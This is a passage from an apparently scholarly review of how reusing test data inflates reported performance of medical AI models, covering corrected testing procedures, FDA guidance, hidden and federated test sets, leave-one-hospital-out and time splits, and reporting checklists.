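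Keeping the chance of any wrong approval across the whole tree below 10% protects the developer on every path. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 0.10 equally among the 32,767 hypotheses. Each test then needs a p-value below about 0.000003, which would block many good updates.

Feng and colleagues gain power in two ways. The first is to pass an approved update's share of α on to later ones. With the settings in their simulations, if an update is approved at a level of 0.05, 80% of that, or 0.04, is added to the next update's own share. If the next one fails, the one after it receives 80% of the remaining 0.01, or 0.008. This does not raise the overall risk. If the approved update really was acceptable, no mistake occurred and its share of α is still available. If it was unacceptable, a wrong approval has already happened, and further ones do not add to the risk because the 10%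 limit is on the chance of making at least one.

The second gain comes from the similarity between updates, which makes lucky results less likely, as it did with the ImageNet models. One version of the procedure uses the similarity among consecutive refused updates. Another requires the developer to describe in advance exactly how a hypothetical series of updates would be produced, such as by retraining on all new data every month. The closer the real updates stay to this plan, the less correction they need. The procedure never reveals how the hypothetical updates performed, because that would give the developer more information about the test set.

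### Results in simulations and in eICU

In the first simulation, the developer tried to overfit to 100 test cases. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable. Testing each change at the 10% level without correction led to at least one wrong approval in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, this procedure indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a wrong approval to about 10%.

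A second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer retrained a model as new data arrived and could submit up to 15 updates, which the procedures tested on 800 cases.

| Procedure | Updates approved, on average |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction over the whole tree | 2 |
| Passing on α after an approval | 4.5 |
| Also using similarity within a run of refusals | 5 |
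| Also using similarity to a plan fixed in advance | 5.5 |

Most of the improvement came from passing on α, and accounting for similarity added up to one more approval. The last approved model had an average AUROC of 0.80 with the planned-update procedure and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction.

A developer normally cannot measure progress from a yes or no alone. In these experiments, the required gain in AUROC therefore rose by 0.01 after every approval, so each approval also showed that the model had improved by at least the required amount.

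The team then used eICU to update a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first version on 40 admissions, added new admissions one at a time and tested up to 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To pass, an update had to improve AUROC, and its average predicted risk had to be within 0.05 of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order as before, but the differences between them were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

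This is encouraging for clinical data, but a model trained on 40 patients is easy to improve. The maker of a mature product might hope to gain 0.01 from an update, and 500 admissions would probably be too few to confirm a gain that small with any of these procedures.

### FDA guidance

In August 2025 the FDA issued the final version of its guidance on model updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in advance and can then make them without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

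On its research page, written when this guidance was still a draft, the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers want to reuse test data because good medical datasets are hard to collect. It warns that repeated testing can produce misleadingly optimistic results, and says that methods for safe reuse are needed. It lists the paper by Feng and colleagues as a resource. The listing reflects research interest and is not regulatory approval of the method. Feng and colleagues state that their paper does not necessarily represent the FDA's official views.

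Other FDA documents make nonbinding recommendations relevant to reuse. In 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, the FDA asks manufacturers for a history of how they built and used their training and test databases. A reviewer could then see that a test set had already been used to test 30 earlier versions of the software, though the history alone would not show how much the latest score was inflated.

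In its principles for good machine-learning practice, the agency also asks developers to keep training and test data independent, accounting for shared patients, sites and methods of data collection. A user quotes the principles in *references for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation*, a discussion on a forum for regulatory specialists.

### Why these methods need a gatekeeper

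Thresholdout and the update procedure both assume that someone controls the test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the arrangement as one party holding the data while an analyst submits models and receives scores. The data holder can add noise, answer only yes or no, and refuse further requests.

Nobody can withhold the labels and release only noisy scores when anyone can download the dataset. A researcher who has the PadChest labels can calculate exact scores and has no reason to ask for noisy ones. PhysioNet checks who its users are and makes them agree to terms, but it cannot count how many models they test once they have the files. The rules for rationing α similarly rely on a record of tests that nobody keeps. Thompson and colleagues point out that if researchers agreed to ration α on an open dataset, one person who ignored the agreement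 could defeat it.

The CheXpert leaderboard did have a gatekeeper, since its organisers ran the submitted code on a hidden test set. They could have added Thresholdout without changing how teams took part. A manufacturer could also have an independent group hold its test data.

If many teams used the same test set, a gatekeeper would also have to decide how to divide the budget. One careless team could use up a shared budget, while separate budgets would encourage people to register several times or pool their answers. Thompson and colleagues note that research on reusable test sets generally considers only one user.

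### Unrepresentative test sets

All these procedures protect only the claim that the reported result holds for new patients from the population that supplied the test set. A Boston test set contains no information about patients in Alicante, so adding noise or requiring a lower α cannot reveal that a model does worse there. For the same reason, the procedures cannot detect labelling mistakes that software has made throughout the dataset. In a companion document on testing radiology software with clinicians, the FDA recommends that study cases represent the patients the product is intended for.

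An outdated test set can block useful model updates even if it is protected. Suppose a hospital introduces a new treatment in 2026, and a developer updates a mortality model to reflect it. The updated model may do worse than the old one on a test set from 2020 because none of those patients had the treatment. A procedure that correctly controls the error rate would then reject the update, and only data from newer patients could show that the hospital needs it.

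## Safeguards in study design, reporting and data stewardship

Statistical safeguards, such as adding noise to scores or tightening a significance threshold, cannot make up for testing on the wrong patients. Other safeguards change which patients a team tests on, who holds the test data, or what authors must disclose. Most involve little statistics, but several require data that few teams have.

### Holding out one hospital at a time

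If a team pools data from several hospitals and splits them at random, patients from every hospital end up in both the training and the test set, so the model never meets an unfamiliar hospital. In leave-one-hospital-out testing, the team instead:

1. sets aside all the patients from one hospital;
2. trains and tunes the model on the other hospitals;
3. tests it on the hospital it set aside;
4. repeats this until each hospital has served as the test hospital once.

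Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained networks on two of three X-ray datasets and tested them on the third, for two of the three possible pairings. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.85 on held-back patients from those datasets, but 0.69 on CheXpert. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert scored 0.82 internally and 0.77 on ChestX-ray14. A random split of the pooled data would have missed both drops. The team suggests that the networks may have learned to distinguish the datasets and then used the shortcuts specific to each one.

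Pooling did not make the models much more general either. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR alone scored 0.73 on CheXpert, better than the pooled network's 0.69. But the pooled set had fewer than half as many images as MIMIC-CXR, so the difference may be due more to the amount of data than to mixing hospitals.

Holding out each hospital also shows how much performance varies between hospitals. Suppose ten held-out AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.06, and each has a standard error of 0.03. Removing the sampling error leaves a real standard deviation between hospitals of √(0.06² − 0.03²), or about 0.05. At an eleventh hospital of the same kind, the true AUROC could easily be 0.1 above or below the average.

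The procedure takes a lot of computing. On eICU it would mean training 208 models, and many of the scores would be imprecise, so a team might hold out groups of hospitals instead. It also cannot reveal a flaw that all the hospitals share. The eICU hospitals are all American and all used the same remote-monitoring service, so consistent scores across them would be weak evidence about a hospital in Amsterdam. A team that has only MIMIC cannot use this safeguard.

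### Splitting by calendar time

A split by date tests whether a model built on earlier patients would have worked on later ones. Zhou and colleagues' year-by-year tests are the best evidence that this matters, since random splits mostly gave higher scores than splits by date.

PadChest's exact dates make it easy to split the data by time, but in MIMIC-IV an admission known only to fall between 2015 and 2017 could belong on either side of a split at the end of 2016. Dropping such admissions keeps the two periods separate but loses some data around the boundary.

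Splitting a dataset by date reserves the newest patients for testing, although they are the most relevant to a hospital that wants to use the model. Developers may therefore retrain on all the data before release, which leaves the released version untested. A team can also hold out both a hospital and a period. This test is harder and more realistic, but if the score falls, the team will not know whether the change of hospital or the change of period caused it.

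### Fixing the protocol and saving one dataset

A protocol written before the results are known limits how much a team can adjust its methods to get the answer it wants. It should name the datasets, the label mapping, the main score and the comparisons. For example, the team would have to decide whether to count uncertain pneumonia labels as positive, a choice that can more than quadruple the prevalence of pneumonia in CheXpert's training data. Protocols rarely cover everything, as Badea and colleagues found when both of their models missed the accuracy threshold.

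Fixed protocols work less well with open data. A registration date shows when the team wrote the protocol, but the team may have worked with MIMIC for years and may already know which outcomes are easy to predict.

Teams can also reserve one dataset for the final test. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) presents its checklist as an international consensus. The checklist defines testing as a single, final evaluation on strictly unseen data that informs no design choices. Under this definition, a group could train on MIMIC-CXR, use CheXpert to choose between methods, and test on PadChest only after settling everything else. The test data would not be unseen if the group had started from RAD-DINO, whose training data include PadChest.

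Testing only once is a problem when an error spoils the result. For example, a model might score 0.5 on PadChest because the team scaled the pixel values incorrectly. Fixing the error and rerunning the test is sensible, but a team that looks for errors only after a bad score will fix the ones that lower its results and miss the ones that raise them. It would be better to set aside a few hundred PadChest images beforehand to check the software, run the test once on the rest, and report any rerun.

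### Estimating external performance without external data

Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, note that most research groups and companies have limited access to data for external tests. Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a model's score on external data using only the original dataset. Their method looks for shortcuts that come from how a hospital acquired its data, such as scanner settings that differ between sick and healthy patients.

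1. Train a model normally and measure its internal AUROC.
2. Randomly rearrange the pixels within each image, so that no anatomy remains. The mix of dark and bright pixels stays the same.
3. Train the same kind of model on the scrambled images and test it on scrambled test images.
4. Subtract whatever the scrambled model achieves above chance from the internal score.

For AUROC, this gives

estimated external score = internal score − scrambled score + 0.5

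A network trained on scrambled MIMIC-CXR images reached 0.63, even though a radiologist could learn nothing from those images. The estimate of the normal model's score on CheXpert is therefore 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. The published table lists it as 0.73, presumably because of rounding. The model's actual score on CheXpert was also 0.73.

The team ran 11 such tests on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and discharge summaries. For text, it scrambled words and letters. The table gives seven of the tests.

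| Trained on | Tested on | Internal | Scrambled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Covid-19 X-rays from Kaggle | Private X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
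| PTB-XL heart recordings | LUDB heart recordings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | Private summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Ong Ly and colleagues report that internal scores were too high by 0.20 on average, while their estimates were too low by 0.04. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the second figure. With all 11 tests counted equally, the average absolute error was about 0.17 for the internal scores and about 0.05 for the estimates. The estimate was closer than the internal score in eight of the 11 tests, but further off in both tests of the model trained on CheXpert alone, whose score had hardly fallen.

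An average error of 0.05 is only slightly better than guessing 0.70 every time. The external scores all lay between 0.58 and 0.77, so that guess would have given an average error of about 0.06, though only someone who had seen the results would have known to pick 0.70. A more convincing test would use many new pairs of hospitals and compare the method with simple guesses fixed in advance.

The method also treats every feature that survives scrambling as a shortcut. Obesity changes the brightness of an X-ray and is a real risk factor for an enlarged heart, so some of what the method subtracts may be medically useful. Scrambling also destroys shortcuts that depend on shape or position, such as a hospital's marker in one corner, so the method misses them unless they change the overall brightness. It cannot detect labelling mistakes that two hospitals share, and it gives the same estimate whichever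 hospital the model moves to. It needs only one extra training run, so it is a reasonable early warning, but Ong Ly and colleagues still recommend testing on held-out data from independent hospitals.

### Hidden test sets and what became of CheXpert's

An organiser who keeps the test set on a server can stop developers from training on it or copying its labels. CheXpert's organisers used the CodaLab platform to keep both the images and labels hidden. According to *CheXpedition*, 94 models were on the leaderboard by November 2019. The final leaderboard in Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?* has more than 200 entries, the latest from November 2022.

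Teams still saw their scores, and some submitted many versions. Two entries from 26 December 2019 have names ending in "ensemble35" and "ensemble37", and both scored 0.925. The best score rose from 0.907 for Stanford's baseline in January 2019 to 0.930 that September, and no later entry beat it by 0.001 or more over the next three years. The top ten entries lie within 0.003 of each other, so with 500 studies their order means very little.

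Keeping the code also let researchers run old models on new data. Rajpurkar and colleagues used CodaLab for both their NIH comparison and a test on smartphone photos. A physician photographed the CheXpert test X-rays displayed on a computer monitor, allowing five seconds per image. All eight models did worse on the photos, and their average Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.570 to 0.534. The patients and labels were the same, so the drop came from the photography.

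The CheXpert competition has closed, and Stanford has published the test labels with links to the images. Anyone can now tune a model to them, so a CheXpert test score in a new paper is weaker evidence than the same score on the old leaderboard. But publication also made the test set more useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a model relies on the right part of an image. Researchers can do this with radiologists' outlines of the abnormalities in the 668 test X-rays, which are available from Stanford AIMI, the university's centre for AI in medicine and imaging.

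A more recent contest, the 2026 round of *CXR-LT*, gave teams less feedback. CXR-LT is a series of competitions on chest X-rays that include rare findings. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a seven-week development phase, in which teams saw their scores immediately, followed by a blind test of about two weeks, in which each team could submit at most five sets of predictions and saw no results. Teams therefore could not tune to the test scores. They did receive the test images, though, so they could in principle have asked a radiologist to label them, which was impossible under the CheXpert arrangement.

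Even without feedback, a team that submits several entries can benefit from luck if only its best score counts. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) reports that the organisers of the 2024 round hid the leaderboard during the test but kept each team's best submission. In the earlier example of similar models tested on 187 positive cases, the best of five would score about 0.008 too high on average, and the best of 20 about 0.013 too high. Asking each team to name its final entry in advance would remove this advantage.

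The main objection to hidden test sets is that outsiders cannot check them the way Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists checked open data. A wrong label on a closed server could lower good models' scores for years without anyone noticing.

### Renewing a test set

Even a well-guarded test set becomes less reliable as scores on it accumulate, and its patients become less like current ones. One task in the 2024 CXR-LT contest used a hand-labelled test set derived from the 2023 contest. Such reuse is understandable because good labels are expensive.

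Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) needed about 3,000 readings by radiologists to produce the 200 test cases in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Software suggested labels for 1,000 X-rays that had never been public. Seventeen specialist radiologists from four countries then checked the labels, with three radiologists reading each image. The team kept the 381 images for which at least two of the three fully agreed with the labels, and chose 200 of these.

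The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released 100 of the cases and keeps the other 100 for its own evaluations. This partly answers the objection about scrutiny, because the team divided the cases at random. If outsiders find wrong labels in the released half, the other half probably has a similar share. The test set is also small. If a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, the 95% interval around its accuracy is about ±8 percentage points, and some findings appear in fewer than ten of the 200 images. Dropping images on which the radiologists and the software disagreed probably also made the test easier than everyday practice, although the team favoured rare findings and patients with several abnormalities.

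Continuous collection makes it possible to renew a test set without rebuilding it. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection that began during the Covid-19 pandemic, receives images in batches. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* describes how MIDRC puts about 20% of each batch into a closed set that is demographically similar to the open one. It first assigns new images of existing patients to the set that holds their earlier ones, so that no patient is in both. MIDRC tests an algorithm on the part of the closed set that fits the algorithm's task. According to *MIDRC-MetricTree*, the purpose is to assess algorithms without bias and support regulatory approval.

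Scores from different years are hard to compare when the test set changes. If a new model scores 0.92 on this year's cases and an older one scored 0.90 on last year's, the new cases may simply be easier. The organisers can check by rerunning the older model on the new cases, which is another reason to collect code rather than predictions.

### Sending the model to the hospitals

Hospitals have reasons not to hand over data. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, list liability if someone steals or misuses the data, privacy law, and public distrust. Preparing the data also costs money up front, while most of any profit may go to the AI developer. Their platform, MedPerf, leaves the records where they are:

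1. A committee defines the task, the data format and the scores.
2. Each hospital prepares its own data and registers them with a central server, without uploading any patient records.
3. Developers package their models so that they can run on any site's computers.
4. Each hospital runs the models on its own patients.
5. Only the scores go back to the server.

This approach, called federated evaluation, reveals far less about patients than federated training, in which hospitals repeatedly send back updates to a model's internal weights. The largest trial was a competition on outlining brain tumours, which used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models generalised well on average but failed on some kinds of data. An average over all the sites would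 have hidden those failures, as would a test at one or two hospitals.

MedPerf's early users complained that the documentation was thin and that error messages gave too little detail for them to fix problems. The platform also showed so little information about each dataset that administrators had to check by hand whether a model and a dataset were compatible. Karargyris and colleagues say they have since rewritten the documentation.

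The design also requires each hospital to supply staff, computers and labels, and developers to let their models run on other people's machines, which some companies may refuse to do. Outsiders cannot tell whether a low score at one site reflects unusual patients or badly prepared data. If developers can submit as often as they like, they can still tune their models to the 32 hospitals, though this would be harder than tuning to one.

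### Testing locally before use

Before using a model, a hospital can run it on its own patients without showing the results to doctors. This is the most direct test of whether the model suits that hospital. It would have revealed that the Boston model underestimated the risk of death at Stanford, as Röösli and colleagues found. In a sample of 500 stays, the model would have predicted 35 deaths, but about 51 patients would have died, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

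Models are much harder to test on rare conditions. Measuring AUROC for pneumothorax to within ±0.05 requires 66 cases. A small hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year would collect that many in about five months at the prevalence in MIMIC-CXR, but would need more than four years at the prevalence in PadChest. Someone would also have to label the images. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar hospitals nearby, or begin by checking the alarm rate and the average predicted risk, which requires far fewer patients.

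A hospital that cannot test a product itself can still question the seller. *To buy or not to buy*, a guide for radiology departments, treats any overlap between the training data and the tuning or test data as a red flag. It also tells buyers to ask whether the test patients resemble their own in age, body mass index and disease prevalence, and whether anyone independent of the developer has validated the product.

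External accreditation may make such checks more common. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology has launched the first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. The programme is too new for anyone to know whether accredited facilities will catch more failures.

### Reporting guidelines

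Three sets of guidelines cover much of what a reader needs to know to judge a test. They overlap but differ in emphasis.

| Guideline | What it covers | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Clinical prediction models | Source, setting and dates of the data; how the authors divided them; differences between the development and evaluation data |
| CLAIM | AI in medical imaging | Data sources; whether the training and test sets are separate by image, patient or hospital; testing on external data |
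| STANDING Together | Health datasets and their use | Origin of the data; which groups they include or may miss; checks for groups in which a model does worse |

Applying a checklist takes hours rather than months and can expose a serious problem, as it did when TRIPOD+AI was applied to the Kaggle stroke and diabetes datasets. But studies using those datasets had already passed peer review, so checklists help only if authors or reviewers apply them.

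Authors do not always follow the checklists they cite. The most scrutinized checklist is CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli reviewed papers that cited it. According to the European Society of Radiology's summary, *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, 70 of the papers (59%) mentioned some adherence without offering proof. When the reviewers checked authors' claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid, with a range of 57% to 93% across items. A completed checklist is useful but still needs checking, especially on points that decide whether a test is independent.

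Even an accurate checklist includes only what authors know and choose to disclose. Few authors could say how many other teams had already tuned models to the same test set, but authors could at least state how many of their own models they ran on it.

### Versions, identifiers and registers

Readers can't tell from "we used CheXpert" which release, images and labels a study used. Citing a numbered version with a permanent identifier solves part of this problem. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* cites its datasets this way, for example version 3.0.0 of a voice collection on PhysioNet, with its own DOI. The version also matters when checking for overlap between datasets, because the CareVue subset of MIMIC-III excludes only patients who appear in version 2.0 of MIMIC-IV. The choice of host also matters. Of the dataset hosts that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss, including Zenodo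 and the Open Science Framework, only PhysioNet consistently collects detailed documentation.

Registers go further by recording how people use a dataset. RSNA's *Data for AI* describes ATLAS, a searchable catalogue of models and datasets in a standard format. One entry, RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset*, records how one 2024 study used the data. The researchers divided 191,027 frontal images from the original training set into new training and validation sets, then tested on 202 images from the original validation set. Readers can see from this entry that the study's "test set" came from images CheXpert's creators had released for choosing between models, not from the hidden test set of 500 imaging studies. A register of published studies omits unpublished experiments, which also contribute to test set reuse.

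In October 2026 the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published TRAM-AI, a checklist for people who publish imaging datasets. Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, reports that 33 experts rated 16 draft items over two rounds. They merged one item into another and dropped one as impractical, which left 14. The team then tried the checklist on ten public datasets.

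| Item | Datasets that met it |
|---|---|
| Trusted repository | 9 of 10 |
| De-identification | 9 of 10 |
| Mapping of images to patients | 9 of 10 |
| Standard list of training and test cases | 3 of 10 |
| Automated check for damaged files | 1 of 10 |

Researchers can make their own split and check their own files, so "often unusable" goes too far. Without the lists, though, results are harder to compare, and researchers can more easily put the same patient on both sides of the split by accident. Ten datasets are too few to show how common these gaps are. For patient mapping, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues counted six of ten rather than nine, a difference that could be chance.

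A standard list of test cases leads every team to tune to the same patients. Dataset owners could reduce this problem by publishing a standard split for development and withholding data from a further set of patients, as MIDRC does.

### Matching safeguards to problems

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out each hospital in turn | Pooled tests that hide failure at a new hospital | Flaws that all the hospitals share |
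| Splitting by calendar time | Models that learn from future patients | Differences between hospitals; approximate dates |
| Fixed protocol | Choosing labels, scores or comparisons after seeing results | What the team already knew about open data |
| One dataset kept until the end | Tuning to the external test set | Pretrained networks that have already seen it |
| Scrambled-data estimate | Some shortcuts, when no external data exist | Shortcuts based on shape or position; labelling mistakes |
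| Hidden test set | Training on test cases or copying their labels | Tuning through returned scores; mistakes that outsiders cannot find |
| Renewed test set | Repeated reuse; outdated patients | Cost of new labels; comparison with older scores |
| Federated evaluation | Too few test hospitals; barriers to sharing records | Work for each hospital; data that outsiders cannot inspect |
| Local testing | Published tests on patients unlike the hospital's own | Rare conditions at small hospitals; changes after the test |
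| Reporting guidelines | Undisclosed data sources, splits and overlap | Inaccurate or incomplete claims |
| Versions, identifiers and registers | Confusion about which data a study used | Unpublished experiments; unofficial copies |
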